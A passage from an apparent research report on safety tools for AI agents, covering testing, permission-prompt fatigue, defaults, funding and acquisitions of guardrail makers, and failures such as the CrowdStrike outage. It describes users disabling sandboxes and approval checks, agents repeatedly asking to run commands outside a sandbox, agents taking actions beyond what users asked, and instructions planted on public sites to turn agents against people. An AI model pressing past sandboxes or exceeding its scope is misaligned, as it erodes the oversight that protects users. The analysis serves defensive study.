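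All 12 products eventually stopped all 50 attacks, so a simple count of blocked attacks would not have distinguished the two that failed the test from the ten that passed. The two that failed were slower, stopping 74% and 80% of the attacks in the first phase, while the other ten stopped between 86% and 100%.

The report also estimates what each product would cost a company with 5,000 computers over five years, including the cost of late responses and disruption to harmless work. CrowdStrike's estimated total was lower than ESET's, $1,245 against $2,132, mainly because ESET's product interfered more with harmless work. A buyer who compared only protection scores and list prices would have chosen ESET, which scored about the same as CrowdStrike (98.0% against 97.7%) and had a list price of $152 per computer against $475. The estimated totals rest on rough assumptions, such as $4.4 million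 for an average breach.

Laboratories publish less about the products that fail. AV-Comparatives lets vendors that miss certification stay anonymous, so the two failures in 2025 appear only as "Vendor A" and "Vendor B". For its 2025 test of whether attackers can disable a security product, it published reports only on products that passed. Anonymity may persuade more vendors to take part, and the laboratory sends those that fail the details they need to improve. But a buyer who finds no certificate for a product cannot tell whether the product failed or was never entered.

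Vendors then advertise the results selectively. In May 2026 AV-Comparatives (2026) certified nine products for detecting attacks. Bitdefender advertised that it "finished first" among the nine. Palo Alto Networks, a rival, titled its announcement about the same test *Cortex XDR is the Only Endpoint Security Market Leader Certified* (2026). Both claims can be true, since the second depends on who counts as a market leader.

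Testing of agent safety tools is less developed. AMTSO's guidelines for testing them were still a draft in June 2026. AV-Comparatives' summary of its work in 2025 listed consumer and business security programs, anti-phishing products and parental controls, but not agent safety tools.

### What a credible test of agent tools would need

The test cases should be secret until the test is over. AgentTrust's score more than doubled as Yang added rules for known scenarios, and any vendor could make similar gains on a public benchmark without protecting users any better. But secrecy forces outsiders to trust a tester whose work they cannot check. Mittal would have testers act more like notaries, publishing signed records that anyone can reproduce. A laboratory could keep its cases secret during the test and still let outsiders check the results if it released the cases after each round and wrote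 new ones for the next. Outsiders could then catch invented results, though Mittal concedes that signed records do not expose a subtle bias in the choice of tests.

A credible test also needs plenty of ordinary, harmless work, such as tidying folders, installing packages and sending reports. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless actions without a false alarm to show that a tool's false positive rate is no higher than 0.1%, the level at which about half of its daily alerts might be real. That is far more than the 65 in AgentShield or the 166 that Li and colleagues used. Antivirus laboratories already test for false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) explains that the May test included routine administrative work to find products that raise too many alarms. Bitdefender, which had one false alert, says the limit for certification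 was three.

Testers should state where each tool was placed, which agent, harness version and settings they used, and what happens when the tool fails. Otherwise a gateway could get a perfect score on the few actions that pass through it, and a buyer might assume that it checks every action. Guardscope, or a program like it, could verify vendors' claims about coverage before the detection test begins.

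One round of testing is not enough, because the tools, the agents and the attacks all keep changing. HOL Guard's settings, for example, changed within days of a press article about them. Mittal proposes that test results expire after a fixed period, or immediately if the product's underlying model changes. Results for safety tools should probably also expire when a new version of the agent is released, since Verma and colleagues found that the same tool helped some models much more than others. The results of each round should list every product that entered, including those that failed.

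Buyers can measure a tool's false alarms themselves. A company whose agents take 1,000 actions a day could run Prismor or HOL Guard in record-only mode for three days and count the false alarms on 3,000 of its own ordinary actions, which no laboratory can do for it. This would not show how many attacks the tool misses, because a log with no alerts could mean either that there were no attacks or that the tool missed them all. Outside testing is therefore most valuable for measuring what tools miss.

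## Who installs the tools and keeps them switched on

A tool that does well in tests protects people only if someone installs it, connects it to an agent and leaves it running. Four numbers measure how far people have got through these steps, and each can be much larger than the next.

| Number | What it counts | Why the next number may be smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Copies of the program that people or machines have fetched | Updates, repeat installations and automated test systems can add to the count |
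| Installations | Computers that have the tool | The user may never connect it to an agent, or may have turned it off |
| Active use | Computers where the tool is checking an agent's actions | The tool may only keep a record |
| Use at a protective setting | Computers where the tool stops or holds dangerous actions | |

HOL Guard had passed 552,000 downloads by August 2026, according to Pogorelec. Kantor, HOL's president, said the company had no reliable figures on which settings people chose or how many stopped using the tool, and that any figure he gave "would be made up". HOL Guard sends no usage data to HOL unless the user opts in.

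A tool that checks an agent's commands handles file names, web addresses and sometimes passwords, so users have good reason not to want it to send data to its maker. But without that data, HOL cannot tell whether its default setting makes people stop using the tool. Data from users who opt in would help only a little, since they are probably keener on the tool than most. HOL could learn more by recruiting a panel of users, as the Montréal antivirus researchers did, and recording only whether the tool was on and at which setting.

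The best figures on how people respond to safety checks come from the companies that make agents, because they have usage data. Those figures cover the agents' own permission prompts, which are requests for a user to approve an action, but they are also relevant to outside tools with similar prompts.

### How interruption fatigue develops

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, describe how often approval prompts would interrupt users there. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. An automated reviewer approved 713 and refused 7.

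A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 720 requests would need two hours, and if the automated reviewer was right, the right answer would be yes for 99% of them. Approving without reading would save nearly all of that time and usually produce the same result, so the user gets used to approving, and nothing visible happens to discourage the habit.

Reading the prompt carefully may not help much either. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that asks to build a project containing a malicious software package. The prompt shows only an ordinary build command, so the user can't tell from it that the package will read their access key and change the computer's settings.

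Some users eventually get rid of the prompts by telling the agent not to ask again, writing a rule that approves a whole class of commands, or turning off permission checks altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes. Zhong and colleagues describe the same thing happening with sandboxes. When a sandbox blocks legitimate work, the agent repeatedly asks to run the command outside it, and users respond by disabling the sandbox. Turning off the prompts does the most damage, because it hides alarming requests that even a tired user may still notice.

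Developers' own accounts fit this description. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

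*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in records of how reviewers handled code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Approval rose from 30.1% in reviewers' early decisions to 36.8% in their late ones, while they put less effort into their comments. Their approval of code from humans fell over the same period, so they had not simply become more lenient. But reviewing finished code is a different task from approving a command, and better agents could explain part of the rise.

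### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. The company takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests. If 99% of requests are harmless, even a perfectly careful user will approve about 99% of them. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, since a user may reject a safe plan because it is a poor way to do the job.

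In an experiment commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. The vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product.

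Even so, the results suggest that fatigue is only part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they were approving more than four in five even at the start. A tool that interrupted them less often might have kept the refusal rate near 17%, but that would still be poor.

Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that fewer prompts can come with weaker protection. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second saw only the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending,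 sending, deleting and reading private data.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Share of the seven excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Automated review first | 10.0 | 54% |
| Writes rules first | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment did not test this. The groups reported similarly high levels of control. Some approvals were probably sensible, since all 31 people in this group who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

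People in Yan's study refused far more bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. This may be because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Making an outside tool's prompts clearer might therefore help more than reducing their number.

### Knowing about the danger

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

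Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since frequent users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did.

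*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), another user study, found that people became less willing to grant an agent access to their data when it made mistakes. Personal experience may matter more than news, in which case general warnings about agents will lead few people to install safety tools, and many users will look for one only after an agent has damaged something of theirs.

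### The power of defaults

Anthropic reports that by mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed its permission checks or told it not to ask again about operating-system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Manual approval was the default, so a protective default does not stop people from turning it off if they find it too annoying.

Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had fixed a different setting kept it. The coding agent Cursor has similarly made its automated reviewer the default for new users, while existing users must turn it on, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Only about 7% of chats in that mode include an interruption. Both tools are developer safeguards, and they reach people who would never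 have looked for a safety product. Neither company has said how many users later switched the new default off.

The maker of an outside tool has to persuade each of those people to install it, and some tools, such as Norton's Action Shield and Prismor, need further steps before they block anything. Some users drop out at each step, though no published figures show how many.

Antivirus software has reached users by both routes. Home users long had to buy a product or download a free one, and then keep it up to date. Microsoft released a free antivirus program as a separate download in 2009 and built one into Windows 8 in 2012, where it ran unless another product took its place. Windows users could then be protected without making any decision, so the number of computers with antivirus was a poor guide to how many people wanted it. Judging by the infections in the Montréal trial, it was also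 a poor guide to how well the software protected them.

Ad blockers spread because users chose to install them, even though the major desktop browsers didn't turn them on by default. Those users saw the benefit immediately, when the advertisements disappeared from the next page. Users of agent safety tools seldom get such a reward. The comparison would be closer for a tool that made the agent visibly more useful, for instance by letting it work longer without asking for approval.

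Employers impose endpoint security, so its adoption depends on a few purchasing decisions. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, so at least that many were running its product. Most of the people using those devices had probably never been asked whether they wanted it. Employers can spread agent safety tools the same way. Garner Health, a customer that Anthropic cites, turned on auto mode for all 550 employees through central settings.

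Comparing exact adoption rates across these markets would be misleading, because some count licences sold, some count downloads and some count a feature built into Windows. It is easier to compare how the tools get adopted. People with no interest in protection can still have it if it is on by default or their employer installs it. Voluntary adoption works best when users can see the benefit. Most agent safety tools for individuals have no visible benefit and aren't installed by default or by an employer.

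### Who is likely to go without

People who don't know about the risk are unlikely to install safety tools, and their number is probably growing. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), an OpenAI study of Codex, found that the product's active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Bitdefender's AI Guardian and similar tools are mainly for technical users. No survey has measured how many of the new users know that such tools exist, so their lack of protection is only inferred from who uses agents and whom the tools are made for.

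Users of hosted agents often cannot attach outside tools, and the built-in options can be limited too. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents for the web, desktop and browser. These agents tended to offer an AI guardrail as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and users could not always control the guardrail.

Small firms are a less certain case. They often have nobody whose job is to choose and manage security software, and many runtime security products are built for companies with such staff. Some evidence suggests that small teams also use agents intensively. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examined 2,361 open-source projects and found that a larger share of contributors worked with agents in projects with one to five contributors than in bigger ones. However, open-source projects are not firms, and the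 study did not record which safety tools the projects used.

The last group is people who want the agent to do harm. Someone who plans to use an agent for fraud has no reason to install a program that stops it, and can remove one that came with the computer. A tool required by an employer may restrain a dishonest employee on a company laptop. Against a criminal using a personal computer, the remaining protections are the developer's safeguards and whatever defences the victims have.

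### Heavy users and the share of actions covered

A tool that few people install may still protect many actions, because some users' agents are much more active than others'. The earlier example, in which a tenth of users installed a tool, assumed that everyone's agents were equally active. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active individual users of OpenAI's products used Codex over 28 days, but Codex produced 16.5% of the text and code, measured in tokens, generated by all active individual users. On the day they measured, Codex worked for 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee and about 71 hours for an employee at the 99th percentile, who ran several agents at once.

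Intensive use of coding agents on GitHub is also concentrated in a small subset of projects. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) reports that the most active fifth of users carried out 59% of the tasks in a hospital's AI system for searching patient records, though that system is not a general agent. People who take up one new technology early often take up the next. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) found that earlier adopters of Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, were more likely to use its built-in agent.

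Suppose a tenth of users carry out 60% of all agent actions, and a tenth of users install a safety tool. The share of actions by protected users depends on which tenth it is:

- If the heavy users install it, 60%
- If a random tenth of users install it, about 10%
- If only light users install it, about 4%

Low adoption is therefore good enough only if heavy users are the ones who install tools and keep them on. Heavy users have more to lose and are more likely to have heard of the tools, but they also get the most interruptions, so they have the strongest reason to turn a tool off. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more freedom did not report using more safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without close review. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often, although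 they also interrupted the agent more often. This limited evidence leans against low adoption being good enough, but none of it directly measures the use of third-party tools.

Activity is also an imperfect measure of risk. A programmer who runs the same tested job a thousand times a day may create less risk than a newcomer who gives an agent access to a bank account once. Nobody publishes a better measure, the share of risky actions that an active tool checks at a protective setting.

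## Who pays for the tools and what the payers want

Even a free safety tool costs money to maintain. Someone has to write rules for new attacks, adapt the tool when an agent's hooks change and deal with complaints about false alarms. Whoever pays for this work influences what gets done, and the payer is often not the person whose agent the tool checks.

The prices of most tools are hard to find. In October 2026, Agent Security Index could not confirm a public price for 38 of the 62 tools on its list that were not purely open source. In runtime security, 9 of the 12 products had no published price.

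### Free tools and paid versions

A volunteer who writes a safety tool has no customers or investors to please. But nobody can make a volunteer do the dull work, such as testing on an unfamiliar operating system or updating the rules every month for years. Users may also get no help when the tool breaks.

Large companies support some of the free tools. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* lists NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and a set of Meta tools that includes Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall. NVIDIA makes its money from chips and Meta from advertising, so neither needs to make money from its guardrails. That makes their support steadier than a volunteer's, but either company could drop its tools if they stopped helping its main business.

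Other makers give away a basic version and sell a better one. They have to please the customers who might upgrade, usually companies with many agents. HOL, for example, offers organisation-wide rules only in its paid team version. Individual users still get much of the same tool for free, but the maker has little reason to build something that only individuals need.

Free users also help vendors, who can quote their numbers in publicity. Protect AI (2024) bought Laiyer AI, the start-up behind the open-source toolkit LLM Guard, and announced that it would sell a commercial version with extra features. The announcement's headline figure was 2.5 million downloads a month, which counted downloads of the AI models that LLM Guard uses. People had downloaded the toolkit itself about 13,000 times.

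### Subscriptions and bundles

Most products for large organisations are sold by subscription, usually to a security department. The department wants to see what agents are doing, enforce company policy and keep records for auditors. Employees who work with the agent all day don't sign the contract, and they may care more about privacy and avoiding interruptions.

Check Point's AI Guardrails is one such product, and the employer controls its important settings. According to its privacy sheet (Check Point, 2026), the cloud version processes prompts, uploaded files and the model's answers, and keeps data for the length of the subscription and three months afterwards. The employer's administrator controls access and can restrict how long the service keeps prompts. Employees get some protection, since the product hides the name of the person who entered a prompt and masks details such as email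 addresses.

Vendors that sell through salespeople may also neglect small firms, because a small contract doesn't cover the cost of weeks of negotiation. Some other vendors target small firms. Arcjet, whose product competes with Check Point's, publishes monthly prices of $25 for an individual and $299 for a start-up, plus a charge for usage.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare offer guardrails as part of their cloud platforms. These guardrails have to satisfy the platforms' customers, and the providers benefit when customers feel comfortable running more AI there. The providers have less reason to protect agents that run elsewhere, or to publicise how often their own models need stopping. Even so, Amazon's guardrail can check models hosted by others, and Google's works with any model.

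A bundle can also include less protection than it seems to. Cloudflare helps customers on every plan find where their applications use a language model, but it flags prompt injection there only for enterprise customers who pay extra. A firm on a cheaper plan can therefore learn where it is exposed without getting that protection.

### When a toolmaker changes hands

Many toolmakers do not stay independent for long. Of the 83 tools on Agent Security Index's October list, 23 had an acquisition record, and 14 of those records began in 2026. Two of the 23 records refer to the same purchase, and six refer to deals that companies had announced but not yet reported as complete. Half of the audit and observability tools had a record, compared with 1 of the 14 MCP gateways and scanners.

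Check Point (2025), for example, announced in September 2025 that it would buy Lakera, which makes Lakera Guard, one of the guardrails in the comparisons described earlier. Ynetnews reported a price of $300 million in *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features*, and Arcjet says the deal was completed on 22 October. Lakera Guard is now called Check Point AI Guardrails, so a buyer who looks up test results under the new name may miss the old ones.

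Lakera's new owner, Check Point, protects more than 100,000 organisations and can afford to keep Lakera's product going. Customers may also find that the product works best with Check Point's other products, since Check Point bought Lakera to complete a range it sells as a whole.

Guardrails AI had a different kind of buyer, Harvey, which sells AI agents for legal work and announced the acquisition in September 2026 (Harvey, 2026). Guardrails AI publishes an open-source framework that checks a model's inputs and outputs and is downloaded more than 250,000 times a month. Its team was to start work on Harvey's products immediately. Law firms that use Harvey may get better protection, but it will be a developer safeguard, because Harvey makes the agents. The announcement included praise for the open-source framework but no commitment to maintain it.

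### What happened to LLM Guard

Protect AI bought LLM Guard, and eighteen months later, in July 2025, Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI. Palo Alto Networks then began building Protect AI's technology into Prisma AIRS, its own paid AI security platform (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). LLM Guard's last release came out in May 2025, and the project's owners archived it on 9 July 2026, which made the code read-only.

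Users therefore went 14 months without a new version before they got formal notice. The program still installs in the usual way, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, although Protect AI has stated that nobody maintains the toolkit or its models any longer. A company could install it today, see it block a test attack and conclude that it was protected.

In *LLM Guard Is Archived*, Ben describes how LLM Guard's protection decays. Nobody will fix its security flaws or adapt it to changes in the software it depends on. Its scanner for passwords and access keys will not recognise new formats, and nobody will retrain its prompt-injection detector as attackers change their wording. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a replacement, but these consequences follow from the archiving regardless of his employer's interest.

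The open-source licence lets anyone copy the code and continue developing it, which customers of a closed product could not do. PyPI's *llm-guardrails-maintained* is one such copy, advertised as actively maintained. Users then have to decide whether to trust a new maintainer with a program that reads their prompts. As Ben points out, an unmaintained copy has all the problems of the original.

Moving to another tool has its own risk, because that tool's developers may move to other work. In a page updated in late October 2026, Cankurt recommends NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI as maintained alternatives. Several weeks earlier, Harvey had announced that the Guardrails AI team would be working on Harvey's products.

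When the owner of a hosted service loses interest, they keep it up to date until the day it closes, and then every customer loses it at once. That disrupts customers more than archiving a program does, but they at least know they need a replacement.

### Acceptable Ads

A tool funded by the companies whose material it filters may let some of that material through, as one ad blocker does. Adblock Plus, from the German company Eyeo, introduced a programme called Acceptable Ads in 2011. By default, it lets through advertisements that meet a published standard, though users can turn the programme off.

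Wladimir Palant, who created Adblock Plus, saw the programme as a compromise that would keep free websites in business, according to MIT Technology Review's *The ad blocking kingpin reshaping the web as he prefers it* (2015). The programme would also pay the staff who judged which ads were obnoxious. He had considered seeking small donations and asking users to switch the blocker off on certain sites, but decided to charge large organisations.

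*Acceptable Ads explained* (Williams, 2016) sets out Eyeo's terms. An advertiser pays only if the programme will let through more than 10 million extra ad views a month. If 5% of a website's visitors block ads, the site needs 200 million views a month to reach that threshold. About 90% of participants paid nothing. The rest paid a share of the extra revenue, which The Next Web (2015) reported as 30%. If 10 million extra views earned an advertiser $20,000 a month, Eyeo would receive $6,000.

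Those who pay must still meet the Acceptable Ads standard. Under the current rules, ads must be clearly labeled and may fill no more than 15% of the part of a web page that is visible when it loads on a desktop computer. The rules also ban pop-ups and autoplaying videos. Eyeo handed responsibility for the standard to a separate committee, but it still enforces the rules and collects the fees.

The arrangement has been a commercial success. Fees from large companies became Eyeo's main source of income, according to BetaNews' *Adblock Plus updates Acceptable Ads and reveals how it makes money*. AdExchanger's *Adblock Plus parent eyeo ventures into programmatic* repeats a report that most of the company's revenue came from Google. Eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) counts more than 400 million users of Acceptable Ads and gives the share who leave it on as 96% in one place and 94% in another.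 Some of them presumably like the compromise, but the default is also very valuable to Eyeo because so few people change it.

The programme has also survived a legal dispute with Axel Springer. In June 2016 a German court ruled that blocking was lawful but that Adblock Plus could not charge publishers for letting advertisements through (Fortune, 2016). Eyeo won the dispute in the Federal Court of Justice in 2018.

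Users were divided. One commenter on Williams's article told Eyeo to decide whether its customers were the users or the advertisers. Another objected that the standard did nothing about tracking. Williams replied that users came first, and that the standard dealt with format because annoying formats had been the main reason people gave for blocking ads. Protection against tracking was available, but users had to turn it on.

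*Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact* (Roongta, Jose and colleagues, 2025) compared the advertisements that Adblock Plus lets through on its default setting with those shown without a blocker. Trained reviewers checked 600 from each group for deceptive claims, manipulative design, offensive or politically sensitive content and similar problems. In the United States, 40% of the advertisements that Adblock Plus let through were problematic, against 23% without a blocker. For accounts registered to 16-year-olds, the share was 47% with Adblock Plus and 26% without a blocker. In Germany, the shares were 39% and 34%, a difference that could be due to chance.

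These are shares of the advertisements people see, and people with Adblock Plus see fewer advertisements. A user in the United States would still see fewer problematic ones in total if the blocker removed more than about 43% of all advertisements, so the result doesn't show that Adblock Plus leaves its users worse off. It does show that a standard about size and position fails to keep out bad content, and a maker paid by advertisers has little reason to fix this.

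A safety tool for agents could sell exemptions in the same way. HOL Guard's strictest setting under version 2 interrupted the agent whenever it used an unfamiliar MCP server, and the company behind a server might pay to avoid such interruptions. No agent tool is known to sell such exemptions. If one did, an exempted server could do more harm than an advertisement, for example by leaking a customer database. The tool's maker would also have to check the server again after every update, which is harder than measuring the size of an advertisement.

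### Avast and Jumpshot

Avast made money from its users' data while promising to protect it. In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Avast had collected browsing records through its antivirus software and browser extensions since at least 2014. The records covered searches and visited pages, which could reveal a person's health worries, religion, politics or finances.

Avast had told people that its extensions would block tracking cookies and its desktop software would protect their privacy. It had also bought Jumpshot, a rival antivirus company, and turned it into a data business. According to the complaint, Jumpshot sold the browsing data to more than 100 companies between 2014 and 2020, including advertisers and data brokers.

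Avast claimed to remove identifying details first, but some of the data included a permanent identifier for each browser, along with every site visited, the exact time, the type of device and the city. Under one contract, the advertising group Omnicom was to receive all the clicks of half of Jumpshot's customers in six countries, and could match those clicks with data brokers' records on individual people.

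The FTC made its order final in June 2024. Avast had to pay $16.5 million and may no longer sell or license browsing data from its own products for advertising. It also had to:

- delete the data it had passed to Jumpshot, and any products or algorithms built from that data
- tell the affected users about the case
- get clear consent before selling browsing data from other companies' products for advertising
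- set up a privacy programme

Jumpshot had advertised data from more than 100 million people, according to The Record, so the payment was less than 17 cents per person. The order came four years after the sales ended. A penalty that small and late would not discourage every company, though the ban on future sales matters more than the payment.

The case matters for agent tools because Avast now includes agent protection with its antivirus. Its users benefit from the order and the privacy programme. But the sales ban concerns web browsing data and may not cover an agent's commands and files, which can reveal more than a list of websites.

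### A browser extension that offered "AI protection"

Urban VPN Proxy is a free browser extension with more than 6 million users on Chrome. It hides the user's location by routing web traffic through another company's computers. Its listing in Chrome's extension store also promised "AI protection" that would check prompts for personal data and warn about unsafe links in a chatbot's answers.

The security company Koi examined the code in late 2025 and found that the extension was copying whole conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots and sending them to its maker's servers. The copying continued even if the user turned off the warnings or disconnected the VPN, and only removing the extension would stop it. Koi found the same code in seven other listings from the same publisher, including an ad blocker and a "browser guard", and put the total at over 8 million users.

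Koi sells protection against such extensions, so it gains from alarming people. But Urban VPN's own privacy policy confirms Koi's main claim, stating that the company collects prompts and answers and discloses prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". The publisher is affiliated with a data broker, BiScience. Urban VPN's store listing, however, declared that it did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses.

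Users had little chance of noticing the copying. It began with an automatic update on 9 July 2025, so people who had already installed the extension never saw the new consent screen. Those who did see it read that the extension processed AI chats to protect them. Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge, which is supposed to require a review by Google staff.

A safety tool for agents needs much the same access as Urban VPN, which watched chatbots but did not control agents. A tool that checks everything on the user's own machine, as HOL Guard can, at least lets an expert test whether any data leaves the computer. When a free tool sends the data elsewhere for checking, users have reason to find out who pays for the servers.

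### Benefits that go to other people

A maker with honest funding still has to sell something its customers want, and much of the benefit of a safety tool may go to other people. Suppose a tool costs $40 a year and prevents $30 of harm to the user, such as lost files, and $50 of harm to others, such as customers whose records the agent would have leaked. The tool prevents $80 of harm in total, but the user doesn't buy it because they would be paying $40 to avoid $30 of harm to themselves.

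The other people would be better off paying the user any amount between $10 and $50 to install the tool. In practice they are scattered, and most don't know the agent exists.

Giving the tool away doesn't fully solve the problem, because using it takes time. At ten seconds each, the 24 or so daily alerts in the earlier AgentTrust example would take four minutes a day, or nearly 17 hours over 250 working days. Many people would value that time at far more than $40.

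The same gap affects what goes into a tool. For example, an extra check might cost the maker $5 per user and prevent $2 of harm to the user and $20 of harm to others. The check would raise the price by more than customers think it is worth, so a maker facing competition would leave it out. Buyers also struggle to judge quality, which makes it even harder to sell them a check that mostly protects other people.

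Employers close part of the gap because they bear losses that a single employee would not. If $20 of the $50 of harm in the first example falls on colleagues at the same company, the tool's benefit to the company is $50, which exceeds its $40 price, so it is worth buying. The remaining $30 of harm falls on people outside the company and still doesn't affect the decision.

### Total effort, the weakest member and the strongest

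How much one person's protection helps others depends on how their security efforts combine. The economist Hal Varian distinguished three cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004).

Safety sometimes depends on everyone's total effort, as with a shared list of malicious add-ons to which each user's tool contributes reports. In Varian's model of this case, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does the work, and the others leave it to that person. The list exists, but it is shorter than it should be because the contributor ignores its value to everybody else.

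In the second case, safety depends on the weakest member. Suppose ten programmers' agents can all read the same company password, and a leak would cost each programmer $100. If all ten install the $40 tool, each is $60 better off. But if one refuses and an attacker finds that laptop, the other nine have wasted their money. Anyone who expects a colleague to refuse therefore has good reason to refuse too. In Varian's model, the member with the least to gain relative to the cost determines the whole group's level of safety. An opt-in market works badly in this case, but an employer can solve the problem by making the tool compulsory.

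In the third case, safety depends on the strongest member. When Bitdefender's researcher found 22 malicious links on GitHub, the discovery could protect people who had never bought anything from Bitdefender, if GitHub took the links down. Once one search has found the links, a second adds nothing. Suppose the search costs $50,000 and saves each of 100,000 users $5. It is worth ten times its cost, but no single user would pay for it. A large security company might, to gain publicity and protect its own customers, and so might the platform.

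Agents face all three situations, sometimes in the same office. Individual subscriptions don't deal well with any of them, because each subscriber pays only for what the tool does on one machine.

### When wider use weakens the reason to buy

In *Hacker Behavior, Network Effects, and the Security Software Market* (2012), Dey, Lahiri and Zhang modelled a market in which wider use of security software makes attacks less rewarding. Attackers then lose interest, which lowers the danger for everyone and gives the next buyer less reason to pay. This helps explain how a market with many competing vendors can still leave many computers unprotected.

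A simple example shows the effect. Suppose all users are alike and the tool stops 90% of the harm from attacks. Each unprotected user loses $65 a year when nobody has the tool, and 50 cents less for every 1% of users who install it:

| Users with the tool | Yearly loss without the tool | Most the next user will pay | Vendor's revenue per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60.00 | $54.00 | $540 |
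| 50% | $40.00 | $36.00 | $1,800 |
| 65% | $32.50 | $29.25 | $1,901 |
| 100% | $15.00 | $13.50 | $1,350 |

A vendor with no competitors would earn the most by charging $29.25, which would leave 35% of users unprotected. Protecting everyone would reduce harm by about another $1,200 per 100 users. If extra copies cost nothing to supply, all of that would be a gain to society, but the vendor would lose about $550 in revenue.

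The assumptions fit some dangers to agents better than others. They fit text that an attacker plants on a public website or in a popular project for any agent to read. One planted instruction can reach thousands of agents, and the attacker's reward depends on how many of them lack protection. If few enough do, the attacker may not bother.

They fit less well if attackers move on to easier targets. Each new installation then increases the danger to people without the tool, giving them more reason to buy it. Advertising may already work this way. The president of the Acceptable Ads Committee writes in Eyeo's report that as more people block advertisements, the pressure often shifts onto those who don't.

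Accidents involve no attacker, so an agent that misjudges which files are stale will delete the wrong ones just as often whether or not other people have a safety tool. Demand for protection against accidents therefore doesn't weaken as the tool spreads, and the user usually bears much of the loss. This gives a maker that depends on individual buyers good reason to focus on accidents and give less attention to planted instructions that turn a user's agent against other people.

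## Harm the tools themselves can cause

A safety tool can do more harm than it prevents if it breaks something or lets an attacker in. To stop an agent's harmful actions, a tool needs to read what the agent does and interfere with it. A gateway may hold the passwords for every service behind it, and a kernel tool can stop any program on the computer. A mistake in such a tool, or an attacker who takes control of it, can therefore do damage far beyond the agent.

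### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's endpoint security product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel so that it can watch programs start and files change, block malware before it runs, and start working before ordinary programs have loaded. However, an error in kernel code can crash the whole computer.

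CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, and between versions it sent out small files of detection rules to respond quickly to new attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent one of these files to its Windows customers, and their computers began to crash.

In February, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule that could check 21 inputs, but its sensor supplied only 20. The first rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read the missing input, reached an invalid memory address and crashed Windows.

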